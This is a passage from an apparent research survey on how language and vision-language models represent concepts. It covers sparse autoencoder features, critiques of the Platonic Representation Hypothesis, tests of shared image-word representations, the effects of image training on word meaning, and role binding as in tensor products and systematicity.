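| Sensory | Sensorimotor | +5.3% |
| Motor | Sensorimotor | +4.7% |
| Magnitude | Verbal associations | +1.7% |

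All five changes went in the expected direction, so the features can influence what the model writes. Chlapanis and colleagues present the steering only as a check on their labels, because a clamped feature overrides the model's normal activity. Some features also responded to words outside their category, so the social feature, for example, may represent something broader than social life.

Two autoencoders trained on the same hidden states can end up with noticeably different features, because training starts from random values and many lists of features rebuild the states about equally well. One run might produce a single feature for sour foods, and another might produce separate features for citrus fruit and vinegar. Anyone who wants to claim that Gemma has a social feature should therefore train several autoencoders and check that a similar feature appears in each. A missing feature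 is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information. As Chlapanis and colleagues point out, the autoencoder captures only part of the hidden state, and the model may hold information that no feature represents.

Clamping also cannot make the models' lists match people's, because it sets the feature to the same value for every word, while people mention feelings often for some words and rarely for others. A more informative experiment would adjust the feature word by word, within its normal range, to match people's ratings. If the model's lists then moved closer to people's for the same words, the feature would be playing part of the role that feelings play in human concepts.

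## Testing whether words and images share one representation

Researchers have searched artificial networks for something like the hub-and-spoke theory's hub, which is used for both the word *lemon* and the sight of the fruit. They use the phrase "shared representation" for three different findings.

| Finding | How to test it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two models arrange things alike | Check whether pictures that are neighbours in one model have captions that are neighbours in the other | Whether either model could use the other's vectors |
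| A simple map links their spaces | Train a small connector between the two models, then test it on something left out of its training | How much of the link the connector learned for itself |
| One internal feature serves both | Find a feature that responds to the word and the picture, change it, and see whether the output changes in both cases | How much of the concept the feature carries |

To show that a model uses one representation for a word and a picture of the same thing, one would have to find a feature that both activate and that affects the model's output. Neither similar structure nor a working connector would show this, because unconnected networks can arrange concepts in similar ways, and a connector can carry information between networks that store it differently.

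### Do vision and language models arrange things alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and captions are like shadows cast by the same world, so the representations in vision and language models should become more alike as the models improve.

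To test this, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each item *i*, they found the *k* pictures closest to its picture, *N*ᵢᵐᵍ(*i*), and the *k* captions closest to its caption, *N*ₜₓₜ(*i*). The score is the average overlap between these two sets:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}$$

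Huh and colleagues set *k*, the number of nearest neighbours compared, to 10. If three of the ten pictures closest to a photograph of a lemon have captions that are also among the ten closest to the lemon's caption, the lemon scores 0.3. Two unrelated arrangements would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to have arrangements that matched those of the vision models more closely. But the scores reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

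They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some systems learn by telling observations that occur together from observations that don't. With enough data, the similarity between two vectors in such a system becomes

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together and *c* is a constant. If every event has its own picture and its own caption, the captions occur together exactly as often as the pictures do, so both systems end up with the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't pair up this neatly. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues give themselves, and they accept that two models can agree only as far as their data carry the same information.

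Critics soon questioned how general the agreement was. In 2025 Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that it depended on how much information the two kinds of data share, and Hadgi and colleagues found less of it in networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes both results.

Other critics questioned the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways a larger model can score higher without sharing any more structure. First, many measures that compare whole arrangements of vectors give even unrelated vectors a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with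 a 32-layer model this way gives 768 chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures, repeating the whole search each time, and counting only the part of a score above what shuffled data would normally reach. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared from the measures of whole arrangements. Models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once, the scale of the measure and what it compares.

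Koepke and colleagues argued that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, so the nearest neighbours of a car picture may just be other vehicles. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the measure could still detect agreement. In a large collection, a vision model may find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed stable.

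They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Their follow-up with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, supports this less clearly. They used representational similarity analysis to compare vision models with language models that read detailed captions. Within single categories, the agreement between a vision model and a language model was 77 to 85% of the agreement between two vision models. For category averages, it was about 84% (0.79, compared with at least 0.94 for two vision models). By these figures, the models share the details within a category about as well as they share the broad layout. Agreement stopped rising once captions reached about 100 to 250 words, so missing description cannot explain all of the remaining gap.

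Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still match vision models more closely. Koepke's group tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia items. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the trend from the 2024 study predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than their average did. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) that the Wikipedia captions were partly to blame. Across 21 language models, a general-knowledge score correlated with the match to a vision model at 0.46 on Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful human descriptions. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length left the correlation at 0.59, so quality seems to matter more than length.

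This reply addresses only part of the criticism. The 21 models include both old and new ones, so a correlation across all of them could persist even if the newest had stopped improving. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items at a time, so they measured the broad structure that Koepke's group already accepts.

With good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 for agreement about neighbours, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, scored lower than the best separately trained pairs. Agreement about neighbours is therefore different from the ability to match captions to pictures.

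If a vision model and a language model arrange concepts similarly enough, a researcher should be able to match pictures to words without being told any of the pairs. In a study that Ramidi and Scharp review, Schnaus and colleagues looked for the pairing that best lined up the distances in a vision model with those in a language model. With ten categories, they could check all 3.6 million possible pairings, and they matched up to 100% of the categories correctly. A larger-scale version of the method correctly classified 51.1% of pictures from a standard ten-category collection, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Koepke and colleagues caution that such results come from small, restricted collections.

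Even a perfect match between two models' representations would not show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. If a state occurs with both lemons and wax lemons, the correlation alone cannot show whether it represents lemons or anything that looks like one. Two models could therefore match perfectly while both track only appearance. The paper suggests studying representations through the tasks they support, which researchers can do once they connect the two models.

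### Does a simple map link the two spaces?

In a 2023 study, Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, which turned picture vectors into vectors that the language model could process like words. Both models stayed *frozen*, so training changed only the map. Huh and colleagues report that this was enough for the combined system to perform well at describing pictures and answering questions about them.

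The result shows that a language model can use visual information after a very simple conversion, but the map is trained on pictures paired with text. If the text contains the word *bird*, the map can learn which pictures go with that word, just as a probe can learn the task it is supposed to test. A linear map can also carry enough information for a caption without making the two spaces coincide. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that existing vision and language representations cannot be aligned linearly. They attribute this to the data, so they don't expect larger models or more complex maps to solve it. They also found fewer failures in vision-language models built on better-aligned parts.

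Tianyang Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, designed a stricter test by leaving some words out of the connector's training. They used 17,336 photographs of 1,216 kinds of thing from THINGS, such as crows and koalas, which belong to 53 larger categories, such as birds and animals. Their system had three parts:

- The image encoder, DINOv2, had learned from pictures alone and had never seen any text, not even category labels.
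- The language models, mainly small versions of Qwen3, had learned from text alone.
- The connector was a small two-layer network, and it was the only part that the researchers trained.

The connector learned from yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest version, no question named any of the 53 larger categories. The researchers then showed the system new photographs and asked whether they contained a bird or an animal.

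Before running this test, the researchers checked that the language models had learned the categories from text, and that the whole system could recognise specific kinds of thing, such as koalas and crows, in new photographs. They also built a version whose language model had random parameters. This version learned to recognise koalas and crows too, so if it failed on *bird*, the reason could not be that its connector had learned nothing.

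The systems with trained language models detected the larger categories above chance, while those with untrained ones were close to chance. Replacing DINOv2 with an encoder trained with captions made no significant difference. Learning from text about crows and birds therefore helped the language model answer questions about pictures.

The measure, *macro F1*, runs from 0 to 100. For each of the two answers, let *P* be the share of times the system is right when it gives that answer, and *R* the share of cases needing that answer in which it gives it. The score averages

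$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

over *yes* and *no*. Always giving the more common answer scored 39.2 in the largest test, and Tianyang Xu's group uses this as the baseline. But a system that guesses at random, saying *yes* as often as *yes* is correct, scores 50, so 50 is a fairer standard for chance.

The system may succeed by a purely verbal rule, in which it identifies a crow and the language model adds that crows are birds. To test this, the researchers trained new connectors on wrong names. One shuffle exchanged names within categories, so that pictures of penguins went with *crow* and pictures of eagles with *cardinal*. The other exchanged names across categories, so that pictures of kayaks might go with *crow* and pictures of hummus with *cardinal*. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B when the training data did not include the names of the larger categories, such as *bird*. Visual similarity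 is the average similarity between DINOv2's vectors for pictures in the same category.

| Names in training | Visual similarity within categories | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.27 | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within categories | 0.27 | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 0.12 | 50.0 |

The score fell to the level of guessing when the pictures in a category no longer looked alike. A purely verbal rule would have worked equally well after both shuffles, because if the connector presents a kayak to the language model as a crow, the model should still conclude that the picture contains a bird. This reasoning holds only if the connector learned the shuffled names, which is plausible because each name still went with a consistent set of pictures.

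Perhaps the connector gives similar pictures similar vectors, and the language model can interpret what those vectors share as *bird*. Pictures of kayaks and hummus have little in common. Consistent with this explanation, the system did better on categories whose members look more alike. How well the language model had learned a category from text made no detectable difference to performance.

The shuffles don't establish whether any set of similar pictures would work, because exchanging names within categories still pairs bird names with pictures of birds. The system might depend on a match between how the image encoder represents birds and how the language model represents the word *bird*, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would suggest.

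Tianyang Xu's group tried to distinguish between these explanations by exchanging names between whole categories, so that the names of birds went with pictures of school supplies. The score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 for correct names in the same small experiment. The group counts both scores as above chance because its baseline was 34.7, but random guessing would again score 50, barely below the score with exchanged names. The difference between the two scores was also not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

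The experiments also cover only one relation, membership in a category, and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The group tried to test spatial relations by checking whether a system trained on *below* could answer questions about *above*. The system never learned the spatial questions it was trained on, so the group could not test whether it generalised.

### Does one feature respond to both the word and the picture?

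In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described *multimodal neurons* in CLIP. One of these neurons responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word *spider*. The neuron connects a word with what it stands for, but CLIP has separate networks for images and text, and these neurons were in the image network. That network received the word as an image, so the finding doesn't show that the two networks share a feature.

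More recent studies look at the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined 5,000 features in LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model that writes text. For each feature, they had another model describe what the five most activating images had in common, and then do the same for the five most activating texts. They counted a feature as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough, and labelled 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The multimodal count depends heavily on the similarity cut-off. Among 249 candidates, it fell from 223 at a cut-off of 0.7 to 23 at 0.9.

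The procedure may also make features look more alike than they are. The describing model received each image with its question and answer, and each text with its image. Two descriptions could therefore agree because of the accompanying material, even if the feature responded to only one kind of input.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that one concept can lie along different directions for pictures and text in models such as CLIP, which place pictures and captions in a common space. They trained one autoencoder on the picture vectors and another on the caption vectors, then found the feature in each that best picked out a category of object. Across 65 categories, the average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90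 degrees apart, so the two directions are related but not the same.

This can make an autoencoder miss a shared concept. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the vectors accurately, and a single feature halfway between two directions 61 degrees apart would capture only about 74% of the squared length of each. If it has enough features, it can reconstruct the vectors more accurately by using one for pictures of lemons and another for the word, but if it has too few, it has to merge some directions. Whether a concept looks shared can therefore depend on how many features the researcher allows.

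Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, changed the training to favour shared features. For each picture and its caption, the autoencoder earns a small reward for activating the same features:

$$L=L_{\text{rebuild}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} z_i^{\text{img}}\cdot z_i^{\text{txt}}$$

Here *b* is the number of pairs in a batch, each *z* lists the feature strengths, scaled to length 1, and *β* sets the size of the reward. They compared this version with an ordinary autoencoder on six CLIP-type models. For the smaller CLIP model, the features active for both kinds of input explained a third as much of the match between pictures and captions as the other features did with the ordinary autoencoder, and four times as much with the reward. Both autoencoders rebuilt the vectors almost equally well, so the same CLIP vectors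 support opposite conclusions depending on how the researcher trains the autoencoder.

The reward could be creating shared features or revealing ones that the ordinary autoencoder had split. Dhimoïla and colleagues checked this on artificial data whose true features they knew. When a shared concept had a single direction, the ordinary autoencoder recovered the pattern of feature use with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the one trained with the reward. When the directions differed, both reached about 0.82. In this test, the ordinary autoencoder missed real sharing, and the reward did not create false sharing. Researchers could check real models by training another autoencoder with the captions shuffled among the pictures. If it found just as many shared features, the reward would be producing them.

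Other methods impose more of the sharing by design. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds up each feature's scores for a picture and its caption, then lets both use only the features with the highest totals. It scored 0.80 on the paper's measure of how well features match across models and inputs, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method without this rule. The closer match makes the features more useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence that the models already shared them, because the caption helps decide which features the picture may use.

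Sharing can also increase when it isn't a training objective. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) encouraged each feature to cover a coherent region of a picture and added no such pressure for text. In one layer of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, the proportion of features with matching visual and verbal descriptions rose by 4.3%. Some features may therefore have looked unshared only because they responded to a mixture of objects and backgrounds in pictures.

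### Changing the feature

The remaining test is to alter the features. Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all features active for only one kind of input and measured how well the models still matched pictures with captions. Their measure of the lost performance was 0.021 or less in five of the six models. It was 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model, so matching in that model depended partly on the removed features.

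They also used text to edit a picture's vector. Starting from the vector for a photograph of a ruby, they added the vector for "is not red but blue" and searched for the nearest pictures, hoping to find a sapphire. Adding the whole text vector produced a vector unlike that of any real picture. When they added only the part carried by shared features, the result was closer to real picture vectors, and searches on a standard set of fashion photographs worked no worse than before. This is good evidence that the shared features mean roughly the same thing for both kinds of input. But CLIP-type models only match pictures with text, and Dhimoïla and colleagues leave open whether models that write text work the same way.

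Lanza and colleagues intervened on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that writes text. They asked it for a story about a person, with and without a picture, and set one feature at a time to about 20 times the average activation. The multimodal feature seemed to change the stories most. However, they tried only one feature of each kind, judged the stories by reading them, and set the activations far outside the normal range.

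A more convincing experiment would find the direction for sourness using text alone, then show the model photographs of honey and move its hidden states along that direction by a normal amount. If the model uses one representation, this should make *sour* a more likely description of the honey in the photograph, just as it should when the model reads the word *honey*. Changes of the same size along directions that matter only for text would serve as a control. A weaker effect on photographs than on text would fit a partly shared representation. If the directions for text and pictures were 61 degrees apart, as in Lee's study, only about half of the change would lie along the direction for pictures.

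## Testing whether training on images changes what words mean to a model

If a vision-language model connects the word *lemon* with how lemons look, training on photographs might also change how it handles the word in plain text. It might recall more reliably that lemons are yellow, or judge better how easy they are to picture. But a model can also learn to answer questions about pictures without changing how it handles plain text. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, call the first kind of model strongly multimodal and the second kind weakly multimodal.

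### The matched comparison

The ideal experiment uses two models with the same design, size, training text and tuning, and trains only one of them on images as well. The researcher tests both on words alone, so that neither has more to go on than the other. A higher overall score for the image-trained model could still mean only that it follows instructions better. Images should help more with *lemon* than with *justice*, so a more informative measure is how much the benefit differs between concrete and abstract words. If *e* is a model's error against human ratings, this is

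$$D=\big(e^{\text{concrete}}_{\text{images}}-e^{\text{concrete}}_{\text{text}}\big)-\big(e^{\text{abstract}}_{\text{images}}-e^{\text{abstract}}_{\text{text}}\big)$$

and a negative *D* means that image training helped more with concrete words.

Comparing commercial models cannot isolate the effect of training on images. Qihui Xu's group could not separate the effect of GPT-4's visual training from the effects of other differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Studdiford's group found lower scores for image-trained models but tested only a few of them.

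Open models allow a closer comparison, because developers often build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to a finished language model and training the combination further. The original and the result form a matched pair, but they differ in more than images, since the further training also includes captions, questions and answers. A third model, trained on the same extra text without the images, would show how much that text contributed. Researchers who train small models from scratch can control all of this, but they use far less text than developers of commercial models.

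### Two pairs that disagree

The clearest reported benefit of image training comes from *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026). The study compared two sizes of Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built on them, and gave all four only text. On seven sets of questions, covering topics such as school science and social situations, the smaller vision model scored 77.5%, compared with 68.0% for its text-only counterpart, and the larger scored 85.5%, compared with 78.8%. Roy and colleagues measured each question's concreteness by averaging human ratings of its words, and the vision models' advantage was largest on the most concrete questions.

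They also looked at how widely the models spread their attention over the surrounding text. Attention tended to be narrower at concrete words than at abstract ones, as expected if abstract words depend more on context. The correlation between concreteness and spread was −0.12 for the smaller text-only model and −0.16 for its vision counterpart. For the larger pair, it was −0.02 and −0.10. These correlations are weak, but they are stronger in both vision models, as predicted.

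Trouble with the answer format may explain part of the smaller pair's question-answering gap. One of the seven sets, PIQA, asks about everyday physical tasks and offers two answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. The smaller text-only model got only 35.3%, while its vision counterpart got 71.9%. Leaving PIQA out reduces the pair's overall gap from 9.5 to 7.1 points. PIQA may have contributed even more to the gap on concrete questions, since it is about physical objects.

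A more basic doubt is whether image training changed how these models process text at all. According to Vercel, a company that offers access to AI models, Meta kept the language model's weights frozen when it added vision to the smaller Llama. A user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, writes that the added layers take effect only when there is an image. If both descriptions are right and apply to the versions that Roy and colleagues tested, the two smaller models should give identical results on text. But their results differed, and so did their attention measurements from the second layer onwards. Either some weights changed, or the difference came from the versions or software used. Comparing the two files of weights would settle this, and until someone does, the Llama result is weak evidence about the effect of image training.

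A second pair gave the opposite result. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 2,082 words for concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5. Their models included the text-only Qwen2.5 and its vision-language counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the root mean square error, a typical distance from people's ratings that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

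| Model and input | All words | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, word alone | 0.745 | 0.715 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, word alone | 0.984 | 0.765 | 1.136 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, word with a plain white image | 1.085 | 0.803 | 1.277 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, word with another word's photograph | 1.178 | 0.924 | 1.375 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, word with a matching photograph | 0.943 | 1.069 | 0.821 |

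The first two rows are the matched comparison. Image training raised the error much more on concrete words, which photographs should have helped with, than on abstract ones (0.367 versus 0.050), so *D* is +0.317.

The choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement with the Llama study. A model that rates every word one point too low has an error of 1, even if it ranks the words exactly as people do, so Qwen2.5-VL may partly have learned to use the scale differently. Roy and colleagues also collected concreteness ratings from the larger Llama pair and found that the vision model's ratings were closer to people's. But they compared the spread of people's ratings of a word with the spread of one model's ratings across different questions, and the two spreads have different causes. Their prompt also asked for ratings from 1 to 7, while the human ratings ran from 1 to 5, which would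 distort the comparison unless they converted one scale to the other.

### When a picture is present

The title of the study by Jiang and colleagues refers to a different comparison, shown in the last row of the table. Giving Qwen2.5-VL a matching photograph reduced its error on concrete words but increased it on abstract ones. Photographs tended to raise the concreteness ratings, which moves them closer to people's ratings for words like *banana* but further away for words like *justice*. For example, people rate *nature* at 2.92, while Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 with a white image and 5 with a photograph. The models showed a similar pattern when they rated how easily a word calls up a mental picture.

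Fifty participants rated how easy 500 words were to picture, with either a white image or a retrieved photograph. Like the models, they gave higher ratings with the photographs, but they did not lose accuracy as broadly. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant reduced some of its errors, mostly on abstract and hard-to-picture words.

These results concern how a model uses a picture while it answers. A person who rates *nature* as more concrete while looking at a forest has not acquired a new concept of nature, and the same may be true of the model. The finding that real images make judgements worse is therefore compatible with the Llama result. The only results that conflict with it are the ratings Qwen2.5-VL gave without an image.

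### Knowing a fact and using it

A model may also get better at answering questions about a concept without any change in the concept itself. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, tested seven matched pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on images. The test had 148,020 questions about written descriptions of scenes. If a description mentioned a dog, for example, the question might ask whether the scene contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly when the question named each of four unrelated categories instead. The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test included no pictures.

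The researchers then asked the models directly about 276 pairs of categories, such as whether a cat is an animal. Most image-trained models did about as well on these questions as their text-only counterparts. The arrangement of concepts in the models' word vectors had also hardly changed, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between each image-trained model and its counterpart. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training left the models' knowledge of categories mostly unchanged but made them better at using it.

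Vision-language models practise answering questions about scenes, so the improvement may come from familiarity with the task. The researchers ruled out memorised answers, because most models did little better than chance without the scene descriptions. They also tested whether accuracy was linked to visual similarity in the Qwen2.5 pair, which had the most noticeable gap between its two models. Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate on categories whose members look alike, with a slope of 0.52, compared with 0.23 for its text-only counterpart. But the standard errors were 0.19 and 0.17, so these figures don't establish that the link is stronger in the image-trained model.

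Singh and colleagues designed a task in which picturing the answer would be especially useful. They gave models a short program that draws rectangles and trapeziums, with the edges listed in random order, and asked how many of each shape it would draw. The shapes are easy to count in the drawing but hard to count from the coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, a vision-language model built on Mistral Nemo, did well when given the drawing. Given only the program, they did far worse, performing about as well as the text-only models they came from. Probes also recovered the number of shapes about equally well from the hidden states of the vision-language and text-only models.

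The researchers partly corrected this by training a copy of Qwen2.5-VL to produce, from the program alone, the internal vectors that the original produced when it saw the drawing. The copy then counted shapes better from text, including in drawings more complex than those used in training, although they had not trained it to count. Ordinary training on pictures and questions does little to teach a model to produce such vectors from text, because the picture is always there when it would be useful.

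### Captions, forgetting and context

Image training can also damage what a model learned from text. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, compared several models that started from BERT, including SimCSE and MCSE. SimCSE was trained further on a million sentences from Wikipedia, and MCSE on the same sentences plus 83,000 captioned photographs. They used representational similarity analysis to compare each model's arrangement of 320 nouns with an arrangement based on 48 of Binder's attributes. The correlation was 0.53 for BERT, 0.52 for SimCSE and 0.45 for MCSE. The text-only models also matched brain scans better.

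Captions are a plausible cause, because they are short descriptions of visible things, and a model that adjusts to them may lose distinctions that matter elsewhere. The researchers tested a related explanation, that image-trained models do badly only because the test sentences don't resemble captions. When they put the nouns into caption-like sentences, every model matched the brain scans better, but the text-only models kept their lead. The type of noun mattered more, as BERT's lead over VisualBERT, another image-trained version of BERT, was statistically significant for the half of the nouns that named events but not for the half that named objects. Training on photographs did not measurably improve the representations of object nouns such as *hammer*, though it may harm them less than those of event nouns.

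*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite order: VisualBERT matched brain scans better than BERT. The people scanned had read each word in meaningful sentences, and the models were tested on the same sentences, without pictures. The more likely causes of the reversal are the context, which may have prompted people to think about what things look like, and the choice of words. Forgetting cannot explain it, because both studies compared the same two models. On these sentences, the newer models LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2 matched activity in the brain's language areas no better than their text-only counterparts, so the advantage also depends on the type of model.

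Developers can prevent forgetting by freezing the language model, but this also prevents images from changing what it does with words.

### Giving a small model visual starting points

In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) avoided the problem of captions by using the pictures before any text. The title refers to Augustine's account of learning words as a child by watching his elders point at things and name them. A language model usually starts with a random vector for each word. Bylinina replaced that vector for every word used as a label in a collection of 563,000 labelled image regions. The starting vector for *banana* was the average output, over regions labelled "banana", of an image encoder that had learned from images alone. The model then trained on about 10 million words of text without visual input, and a matched model did the same from random starting vectors.

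Nine versions with visual starting points did better than their matched models on a test of what objects are like, by 1.3 percentage points on average. The visual start had no consistent effect on grammar tests. Bylinina also built a test of colour, material, size and shape, in which the model had to assign a higher probability to *a cucumber is green* than to *a dune is green*. Across three training runs, the visual start raised accuracy by 2.2 to 2.9 points. These gains are small, but they repeated, and they were in the kind of knowledge that pictures ought to improve.

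By the end of training, each word's vector had moved almost completely away from its starting point, but visual information survived in the similarities among the words. These similarities still correlated at 0.31 with those among the original picture vectors, compared with 0.10 in the matched model.

It is less clear whether the gain came from the words that had visual starting points. Pairs in which both nouns had them gained about three points, and other pairs gained about one. But the words with visual starting points were more common, and once Bylinina adjusted for frequency, the gains were almost equal. She then made artificial pictures for 1,155 more words, which brought no further improvement. This was a poor test, because several words had to share each picture and their vectors came out nearly identical. The model also became better at predicting words such as *the*, whose visual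 vectors were averages over many unrelated scenes. Perhaps any orderly starting point would help a little. Giving each word the visual vector of a different word would show whether the pictures have to match the words.

This small model may have benefited from images when some larger ones did not because it was trained on less text. Bavaresco and colleagues cite work by Zhuang and others in which images helped models learn words most when the models had little text. A training set of only 10 million words may contain few sentences about the colour of cucumbers, while a commercial model's training text probably contains thousands. If so, images should matter less as text increases, except for knowledge that people seldom write down. Researchers could test this by training matched pairs of models on increasing amounts of text.

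### Sound, touch and movement

There is little evidence on sound. Bavaresco and Fernández also tested CLAP, whose language component started from BERT and then trained on 633,526 sound recordings with descriptions. Its arrangement of the nouns had a correlation of only 0.03 with the arrangement based on Binder's attributes, compared with 0.53 for BERT. The training probably damaged what BERT had learned, because CLAP trained only to match recordings with descriptions, while MCSE also kept training on ordinary sentences. A fairer test would use the 40 nouns for sounds among the 320 and compare a text-only model with a version trained on sound in a way that preserved the rest of its language.

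In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) found that image training helped text-based models separate words by meaning but did not help speech-based models, which continued to organise words mainly by how they sound. An effect of images on written words may therefore not apply to spoken ones.

None of these comparisons adds touch or movement, although models' ratings have differed most from people's on movement. A still photograph of someone kicking a ball shows which part of the body is involved, but not the effort or the timing. Robot controllers could help test this, because some are built by training a vision-language model further on records of a robot's movements. A researcher could use probes trained on people's ratings of action to compare the hidden states of the original model and the controller for words such as *kick*, *grasp* and *justice*.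 Training a third copy on the same recordings with the movements shuffled would show whether any improvement came from the link between seeing and acting. The results would also depend on the robot's body, since a controller for a single arm might improve on *grasp* but would not be expected to improve on *kick*.

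## Testing whether meaning has parts in roles

*Dog bites man* and *man bites dog* use the same three words for different events. To understand either sentence, a reader has to connect each participant with its role. Psychologists call this *binding*, a term that also covers connecting a colour with a shape or a box with its contents. Tests on single words cannot measure binding, because a model could rate the words *dog* and *man* exactly as people do and still fail to identify who bit whom.

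### Adding words and binding them

The simplest way to get a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose a model represents *dog* as (2, 1) and *man* as (1, 3). The nouns then add up to (3, 4) in both *dog bites man* and *man bites dog*. The verb adds the same vector to each, so the two sentences get the same total, and no later calculation can recover from it who did the biting.

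In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a remedy called the *tensor product*. Each role has a vector too, and the model multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector before adding anything up. If *f* is the vector of a word and *r* the vector of its role, the sentence becomes

$$S=\sum_i f_i\,r_i^{\top}$$

Let the role of biter be (1, 1) and the role of the one bitten be (1, −1). *Dog bites man* and *man bites dog* then give different results:

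$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The parts can still be recovered. Multiplying the first result by the biter's role vector and dividing by two gives (2, 1), the vector for *dog*. Yet each of the four numbers depends on both words, so the representation is distributed as well as structured. The drawback is that these representations are large. If word vectors have 1,000 numbers and role vectors have ten, each sentence needs 10,000 numbers, and a sentence inside another sentence needs more.

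Adding a role vector to each word's vector, instead of multiplying the two, records the word's role only if the resulting vectors are kept separate. For "dog bites man", *dog* plus biter and *man* plus bitten have the same sum as *man* plus biter and *dog* plus bitten, so the sum can't distinguish the sentence from "man bites dog". A transformer keeps words separate because it has a hidden state at every position. Researchers who average those states into one vector per sentence may erase the information about roles.

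### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property of thought *systematicity*. If thoughts consist of parts, systematicity needs no further explanation, because the same parts and the same rule for combining them produce both thoughts. Researchers could train a network to represent both, but they could as easily train one to represent only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network either leaves systematicity unexplained or contains symbols and rules, in which case it merely implements a symbolic theory of the mind rather than competing with it.

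Smolensky's tensor product was one reply, since it gives a network parts that can be recovered from a vector without storing a separate symbol for each. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that such parts are not really present in the vector, so they cannot cause anything. This was hard to test at the time, but researchers can now change what looks like a part of a hidden state and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

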